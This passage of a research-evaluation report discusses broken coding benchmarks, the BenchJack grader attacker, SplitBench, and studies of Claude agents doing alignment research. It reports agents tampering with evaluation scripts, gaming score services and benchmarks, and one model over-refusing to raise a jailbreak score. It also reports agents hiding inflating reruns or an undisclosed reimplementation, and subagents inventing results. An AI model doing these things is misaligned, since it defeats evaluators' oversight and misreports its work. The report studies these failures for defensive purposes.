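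OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% broken.

The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% were sound, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task did not state.

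*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and estimate how common such faults are elsewhere. The model flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. These figures are rough, because in a test on Terminal-Bench 2 with an earlier model, the auditor found only 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, and 58% of its findings matched one of them. The other findings may be false alarms or faults that the maintainers had missed.

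Excluding the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This suggests that false rejections had lowered the scores, but scores would also rise if the auditor tended to flag tasks that were merely hard.

Repairs have had less success against deliberate attempts to fool the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automated attacker that looks for ways to score well without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them. The flaws were most damaging when the agent and grader shared an environment, or when the grader relied on output the agent could control. Agents also exploit such access without being told to. In AGENT4SCI's pilot, some changed the evaluation script.

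After one round of patches, almost all the original attacks failed. But when BenchJack searched again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Three rounds of patches on the four better-designed benchmarks reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further attacks on those two, but a stronger attacker might.

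### Computing the score outside the agent's reach

Running the tests in a fresh environment does not fully solve this problem. Testing a program usually means running it, and the running program can interfere with the tests or print a false report. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework that separates running the agent's work from judging it.

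In one SplitBench task, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] returns every second letter, "ace". When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the agent's changed files into a fresh environment, where a small program called an adapter runs the extended language on the test expressions and sends back the results. The expected answers stay outside this environment, where a trusted grader compares them with the results, so a false message that every test passed has no effect. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark ran together, gets its own copy of the environment so that it cannot affect the next.

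Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 convert existing programming tasks to this format. It converted 180 of 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Two other models then attempted the tasks, and the original graders and SplitBench scored the same files. The two sets of verdicts agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader then used.

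The researchers also had Opus 5.5 try to pass each task without solving it. In the hardest condition, it could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts, or 75%. The other 42 passed for these reasons:

| Why the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original benchmark | 33 |
| Use of published answers | 5 |
| Expected outputs without the required implementation | 3 |
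| Mistake in the conversion | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

The false-acceptance rate of 25% applies only to attempts designed to fool the grader. The test was also limited because the researchers told the attacker not to try to break out of its container, and the model's safeguards stopped 12 further attempts.

SplitBench was guaranteed to accept none of the 429 attacks that Opus 5.5 wrote during the conversions, because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected all the attacks written for it. The original graders accepted 230 of those attacks.

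SplitBench cannot make a weak test stronger. The original test for a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, for example, checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. Houlamy and colleagues found that at least 34 of the 180 tasks have tests that accept unsolved work. SplitBench also cannot hide answers that are already public, control what an agent does on a website it may visit, or detect how a program produced its output.

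Its design also rules out tasks with a speed target and tasks whose result is a running service. This is a serious gap when evaluating research agents, which often have to make code faster. For such tasks, builders need another way to stop the agent's code from tampering with the measurement.

### Testing a grader before use

Before they used a converted task, Houlamy and colleagues tested its grader with four kinds of submission:

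- the benchmark's own reference solution, which had to pass
- the unchanged starting files, which had to fail
- plausible but wrong solutions, which had to get the same verdict as from the original grader
- attempts to tamper with the grading, which had to fail

These checks catch basic mistakes with little effort. On two of the 202 tasks, the benchmark's own solution failed the tests. An empty submission would have exposed τ-bench's fault immediately. But a passing reference solution is only weak evidence that the tests accept other correct solutions, because they may fit the way its author solved the task. A second solution by someone who has not seen the tests would be stronger evidence.

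Builders can also look for faults by asking an agent to cheat, as Bercovich recommends. He cites an audit of five command-line benchmarks that found over 15% of the tasks were open to reward hacking. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), an independent review of a finished grader found four faults that let bad work through and two that rejected good work. In one of those two, the grader required a currency unit that the agent had no way of knowing.

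The quality checks may also fail. *Benchmark Factory* tested its checks on deliberately broken graders, including one that accepted the agent's own report of success. Together, the checks rejected every broken grader, but only one check caught the grader that relied on self-reports.

Evaluators should follow automatic tests with human checks of real submissions. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), task writers and reviewers read the agents' output and found that the grader had wrongly failed nine of 168 runs. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), where one agent plants bugs for another to repair, two researchers examined 50 repairs marked as failed and found that three were valid (6%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 16.2%).

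This 6% is a share of the failures, whereas the false-rejection rate in the formula is a share of the correct work. The same audit result can therefore come from a good grader or a poor one, depending on how many submissions pass. Suppose 6% of the submissions a grader rejects are correct, and so are all the ones it accepts. If 60 of 100 submissions pass, the grader has rejected 2.4 of 62.4 correct ones, a false-rejection rate of 4%. If only ten pass, it has rejected 5.4 of 15.4, a rate of 35%.

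Reviewers also need to check passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its audit could not detect false acceptances, because all 150 runs it covered had been scored as failures. Checking passes can be slow. In HackBench, Li and colleagues' collection of 169 runs with reward hacking, the median run has 264 commands and the median number of offending commands is one, though the researchers inserted the hacks themselves in 128 of the runs.

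### The cost of strictness

Stricter tests usually lower the false-acceptance rate but raise the false-rejection rate. If the true success rate is 20%, four submissions are wrong for every correct one, so lowering the false-acceptance rate by one point prevents as many wrong verdicts as raising the false-rejection rate by four points adds. At 80% true success, the ratio reverses, and one point of false rejections matters as much as four points of false acceptances. A grader that suited weak agents may therefore be too strict for strong ones.

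In research, wrongly rejected methods may be harder to discover than wrongly accepted ones. Someone may notice that a method is bad when they try to use it, but an agent will probably abandon a good method that the grader rejects, and nobody may look at it again. Unusual solutions are especially likely to be wrongly rejected because test writers are less likely to have anticipated them. In *SWE-Duel*, two of the three wrongly rejected repairs failed because they returned a different but legitimate type of error.

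Overly strict tests can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, so a valid solution without it would have failed. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

Bercovich advises builders to test what a solution does, not how it is written. He describes a file-permissions task with two sets of tests. One checked whether the right people could perform the right operations. The other inspected the permission settings directly and might reject different settings that worked equally well. Builders could instead specify the exact settings in the instructions. That would be fairer to the agent, but the task would then measure the agent's ability to follow detailed instructions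 more than its ability to solve the problem.

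## Two experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents trained other models and tried to raise the scores they received. In both studies, their methods scored well above human researchers' methods. The studies differ in how easily the agents could exploit the grader and in how well the methods worked elsewhere.

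### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If the strong model simply imitates the weak one, it also learns the weak one's mistakes. A good method would get the strong model to use what it already knows and disregard many of the wrong labels.

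The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let w be the teacher's accuracy, c the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and a its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels with some new method. Then

PGR = (a − w) / (c − w).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% accuracy with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, and one that leaves it at 58% has a PGR of −0.1. Each percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, so a random error in accuracy is five times as large in PGR.

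The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Training the student took less than two hours. The chat task was to pick the better of two replies, while the mathematics and coding tasks were to judge whether a solution was correct. Each subject had separate training data for the teacher and the student, and two test sets. One test set resembled the training data, and the other was out of distribution, meaning it came from other sources or contained harder problems.

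The agents developed their methods on the chat data. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions for the test questions to a remote service as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time.

Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings on a forum and copying one another's code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Two of the authors had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23.

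The starting directions seem to have mattered. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result. Agents with directions found varied methods. One method, which reached 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data.

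The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 is too large for luck alone to explain. But the two authors tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for many more hours. The result is therefore weak evidence about what people could have achieved with the same freedom and time.

### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents received scores on the test data throughout the search, so 0.97 is a visible score. Wen and colleagues describe these data as held out, and the agents could not read the labels, but the researchers acknowledge that the test set was in effect a validation set. They report no score for the winning method on fresh chat data.

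Some agents exploited the scoring service by training with many random seeds and keeping the result that happened to score highest, or by using the service's replies to work out some of the test labels. On the mathematics and coding data, agents also found patterns that predicted the labels without the teacher's help, and ways to get the answer without using either model. The authors had not predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts.

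Only a very low limit on submissions, such as ten over hundreds of hours, stopped these tricks. With looser limits, the agents kept using the tricks but submitted more carefully.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score, so the 0.97 is less likely to have come from one of the known tricks. But the researchers had not foreseen these tricks, so they could have missed others.

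The shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data were especially hard to catch because methods that relied on them also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, which are the usual check. This is probably because the builders had prepared both test sets in much the same way. A pattern that comes from how somebody collected the data can then appear in easy and hard problems alike, like the colour cast of one camera in the leaf example. Researchers would need data collected differently to expose it.

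### Moving the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues also tested two of the chat methods on mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code.

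This is better evidence that at least one method was generally useful than the 0.97 is, because the agents had developed that method on a different subject. Still, two methods are a small sample, and one of them failed on one of its two new subjects.

A trial in Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The researchers applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which replies people find helpful. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own preference. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

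Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the full account is 0.78, well below the best. The researchers also suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, since they had it choose between two replies without reasoning first. There is no evidence yet that the agents' methods work in production, though a single attempt of this kind cannot show that they fail there.

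Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems with a measurable outcome. They have strong evidence that agents can quickly find high-scoring methods, but weaker evidence that people can use those methods elsewhere. They recommend giving agents several datasets during the search and testing the resulting methods on new ones.

### Ten failures, several benchmarks each

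*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a design much closer to this advice. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose a target model with plenty of room for improvement.

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote a short description of a training method and submitted the code. If a monitoring model approved it, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The rules banned using benchmark data and training on a stronger model's answers. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they could not adjust individual answers after seeing a score.

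Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in different ways. For each benchmark, the closed fraction is

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the original model's score and the optimum is 1. If training raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, the closed fraction is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. With closed fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0. A method also scores zero if it makes the model worse on any benchmark. This scoring rule gives agents a strong reason to work on their weakest result. If the fractions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 increases it to 0.55, while raising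 one of the 0.9s to 1 increases it only to 0.45.

These were the best results:

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing | 79% |
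| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
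| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Methods also had to pass a capability check consisting of 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This rule is lenient. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, each interval extends at least six points either way, so a model can lose about 12 points and still pass. The score for following instructions fell in all ten reported models, and in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these falls could be noise, but if training had no effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores falling would be only about one in a thousand, assuming independent results. The methods therefore probably did some damage.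 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that capability is unchanged.

### The held-out benchmark and the audit

For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark, which had to test the same kind of failure in different material. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection tested an agent that uses tools instead of ordinary text tasks. The one for power seeking was closer to an ordinary hidden test, because it consisted of more games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. The top method on each leaderboard beat the original model on all ten held-out benchmarks.

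For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for further tests. Because the held-out benchmark had now influenced a choice, they needed a separate test. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents new situations and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. Sonnet also rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The chosen methods improved these ratings in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original targets.

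The audits show that similar benchmark gains can have quite different effects in conversation. The winning method for prompt injection closed 79% of the benchmark gap, and the rating in three-turn audits fell from 8.7 to 2.1 (lower is better). The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap, but the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, little more than a quarter of the way to the best possible rating.

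Much of the later hill-climbing may also have brought little benefit. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard had an audit rating of 5.4, about the same as the winner's. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method had 2.5, close to the winner's 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure. They leave open whether further benchmark gains stop helping or had an effect too small to detect.

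### Optimising a single benchmark

The AIDE² experiment did not show whether the gains transferred because the tasks were varied. An appendix to the August study tests a similar question, using benchmarks instead of task families.

One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

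Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. Almost none of this improvement carried over to the three related tests that each team had not seen, where the winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

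This comparison is the most useful evidence in either study about how to build an environment. The number of benchmarks changed while the agents and target models stayed the same. With several benchmarks, the agents found methods that also improved the held-out benchmark for both failures. The test covers only two failures, and using several benchmarks also gave the agents more questions, which may explain some of the improvement. But more questions of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the methods agents found with one benchmark did little for the others.

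A model can also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too much, since a model that refuses nearly everything will seldom help with anything harmful. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for methods that passed.

The same problem appeared when twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Each version of the model got an overall score out of 100 from Petri audits. The best accepted version scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. The rejected version was better on nine of the ten behaviours but refused too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 rejected versions. Without the check for these refusals, the agents' apparent progress would have been more than twice as large, and the winning model would have been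 less useful.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and had to follow the same rules as the agents. The research team implemented the ideas and ran the training for each one with three random seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best of seven human ideas.

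The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The geometric mean made this difference more important, because an idea that improved every benchmark but one still scored zero. An agent could see which benchmark had not improved and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

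The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, which is 14 points less than the 82% method in the table. Some of that lead may come from picking the best of many noisy scores, a bias that averaging the winners of several runs does not remove. The agents' lead on jailbreaks is too large to be explained by luck.

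The agents needed 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. In another experiment, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. These results suggest that repeated feedback gave the agents much of their advantage. To test this, researchers could show people their scores and let them revise their ideas, or compare the human ideas with the methods agents propose before seeing any scores.

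Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. They treat it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods. Cost is a reason to take that proposal seriously, since model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

### What the new title changed

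The researchers later renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. The abstract now describes the human methods as "one-shot". It also says that the agents' methods "largely" preserved general capability, where one earlier version left out "largely". The revision corrected the description of the experiment and left the main results unchanged.

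The new wording fits the evidence better. The agents reliably raised the scores, doing so for all ten failures, but they closed only 26% of the gap on sycophancy. The fall in instruction-following also justifies the word "largely". Each failure also had several benchmarks on which the target model performed neither perfectly nor hopelessly, which is a favourable starting point for hill-climbing.

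Many alignment problems have no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research that is hard for people to check may look convincing but contain serious errors, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. An earlier version of the August paper argued that its own tasks were safer to automate because fixes were judged against an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible human. This is only partly true, since people chose the benchmarks and AI models graded the answers on some of them. Researchers at Arcadia Impact report in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* that the scores in their own runs often failed to reflect what the task was meant to achieve.

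### Comparing the two designs

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weak teacher's labels | Reducing ten alignment failures |
| Agents | Nine, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per failure, with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What agents submitted | Predictions, without limit | A trained model, after a code review |
| Visible score | PGR on one subject | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
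| Later tests | Two other subjects, one production trial | Held-out benchmark, audit, larger models |
| Human comparison | Two authors tuning known methods | 28 researchers without feedback |

The main results, 0.97 in April and 26% to 96% in August, are on different scales. The April figure is a PGR, which reaches 1 when the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels, while the August figures are closed fractions, which reach 1 only at a perfect score that may be unattainable. In the earlier example, where the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of 79.4%, which closes only 49% (19.4 / 40) of the gap between the teacher and a perfect score.

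The August methods also seem to have transferred more consistently, but their test was easier in one respect. Their held-out benchmarks measured the same failure that the agents had been working on, while the April methods had to transfer from chat to mathematics and code. The August methods could therefore have transferred better because of the several benchmarks, the stronger agents or the greater similarity between the old and new tasks.

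The experiments also differed in how they used Anthropic's own models. In April, the researchers took a method that agents had found on small models and applied it to a large one. In August, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the 65% is a visible score, because it came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimising for. The result is promising for agents that work on the model they are meant to improve, but it does not show that methods from small models transfer to large ones.

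It is also unclear whether the stricter rules reduced cheating. In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because agents had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Wen and colleagues give no comparable rate for April, and the August monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

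The two studies had different results when agents were given different starting directions. In April, one team with directions did considerably better than one without. In August, seven teams working on jailbreaks each started with five different human ideas, but their methods had converged after about 20 attempts, and they did no better than teams without such ideas. The August agents shared a literature review, which may have drawn them towards the same methods. The different problem or the newer model could also explain the result.

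To find out which differences mattered, researchers could give the same agents the April problem under both sets of rules. One group could submit predictions as many times as it wanted, and the other would submit trained models after a code review. Half of each group would optimise on chat alone and half on both chat and mathematics. The researchers would then score each winning method once, on coding data that none of the agents had used.

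## Grading research that has no single score

The agents in Anthropic's two studies always had a score to raise. People had already decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks would count as evidence of progress. In open-ended research, agents have to make such decisions themselves, and a metric is of little use for grading those choices.

### Decisions that a metric cannot grade

Suppose the leaf classifier does well on the hidden test but fails on phone photos, and an agent has to find out why. The cause might be the photos' colours, blur or backgrounds. The agent has to choose which hypothesis to try before it has any scores, and it gets scores only for the ones it tries.

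The agent also has to decide what evidence would settle the question. If all the phone pictures came from one region, a colour correction might raise accuracy because it suits the light there, and the agent would wrongly blame the phones. No one could tell from a high score on those pictures that they were the wrong ones to use.

Knowing when to start over is hard to grade for a similar reason. A new approach often scores worse at first than an old one that the agent has tuned for days, and these scores don't show which would do better after the same amount of work.

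### Blind peer review

Human researchers face the same decisions, and their colleagues judge the results by peer review. Some developers have therefore submitted agents' papers to conferences where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe two attempts from 2025 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The developers of The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

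A single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, even for human work. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and 125 papers are on both lists, each accepts 125 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250. Two committees choosing at random would both accept only about 62 of the same papers, so the reviews do contain some information.

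Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will be accepted. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 117 papers for about $9 each, so 20 would cost about $180. An acceptance means much more if the developers say in advance how many papers they will submit, but no conference can tell whether they have submitted more under other names.

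Reviewers may also miss faults that don't show in a manuscript. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, and found that they used test data during training, favoured easier benchmarks, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. A reviewer with a few hours and no access to the code would have little chance of noticing most of these faults.

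### Shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues developed an alternative they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate on new data whose correct labels are unknown. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data. Neither question included a hint about a promising approach.

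Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had web access, rented GPUs and $3,000 for model use. It could also get reviews from a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable draft.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 (reject) and the alarm paper a 1 (strong reject). The reviewers mostly objected to decisions that a metric cannot grade. In the alarm paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting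 typical words. Its reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this measure may be circular.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing GPU machines, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas. From the logs, the team identified five failures in what came afterwards:

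- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires and relied mostly on small, synthetic or hand-picked data.
- They responded to criticism of the research design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not find a better design.
- They did not back out of dead ends. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, with over 100 hours left.
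- They had little sense of their resources. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

To check whether the OpenClaw scaffold had caused the failures, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mainly on artificial changes to data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen method. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution. OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures, though this was a single run on one question.

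Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limitations but reply that such detailed grading takes days of an expert's time, that the failures were consistent across all five of their runs, including two pilots, and that the papers were unambiguously poor. They also published the reviews so that other experts can judge them. The exact grades are less certain than several of the objections, which don't depend on who raised them. For example, a handful of failed signals cannot rule out all others.

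The lack of a human comparison is harder to answer. The original researchers had months, and nobody knows what grade a good researcher would have received after six days. The team argues that more time would not have helped, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers criticised their choices more than the amount of work. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing to have reviewers grade the agents' papers alongside papers by people who also had six days, without knowing which were which. The agents also had to submit a paper, so an agent without a good answer had a reason to present its failure as a finding.

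### Matching a discovery the agent has not seen

Evaluators can use a known discovery as a target and let the agent choose the method. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 tried to invent a training technique. They had no internet access, and had to choose their own hypotheses and decide when to give up. The grade is the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement in a paper by human researchers. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

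GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, which fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that the agent could consult.

The agents' write-ups were not directly untrue, as Owen and Bye note, but they would have led a reader to overestimate what the agents had achieved. The transcripts show that both agents knew their repeated training runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the work they had built on.

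In the shadow evaluation, by contrast, the team found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. The difference may be due to InnovationEval giving its agents a score to raise, which the shadow evaluation did not, but this is only a guess because the models and instructions also differed.

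A target of this kind soon stops testing whether agents can find the idea themselves, because the paper can enter their training data. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not disclose this, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. These results still give some evidence of how well agents carry out a known idea.

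Choosing a published success as the target also biases the comparison against the agent. Many human teams would use 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a better training technique and find nothing, and few would publish the failure. An agent that falls short of SDPO may therefore be no worse than a typical team with the same amount of compute. It could also discover something useful and get no credit because the chosen measures don't capture it. It would be fairer to use several targets and compare agents with human teams that start from the same baseline.

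### Comparing papers with code and logs

Owen and Bye learned about the unreported reruns because they had more than the write-ups. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the code and logs change a reviewer's verdict. They used 117 papers from ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which three agents from early 2026 each wrote three papers per topic on 13 computer science topics. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, first scored the manuscripts alone from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the files behind it, and the researchers inspected all the papers and files themselves.

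| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Papers that did not match the files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code seemed to match human researchers, but the grading tool barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to a sample that it had rejected, a difference of 0.25. If the tool's scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.52, though this comparison favors the humans because their scores had helped to decide which papers were accepted.

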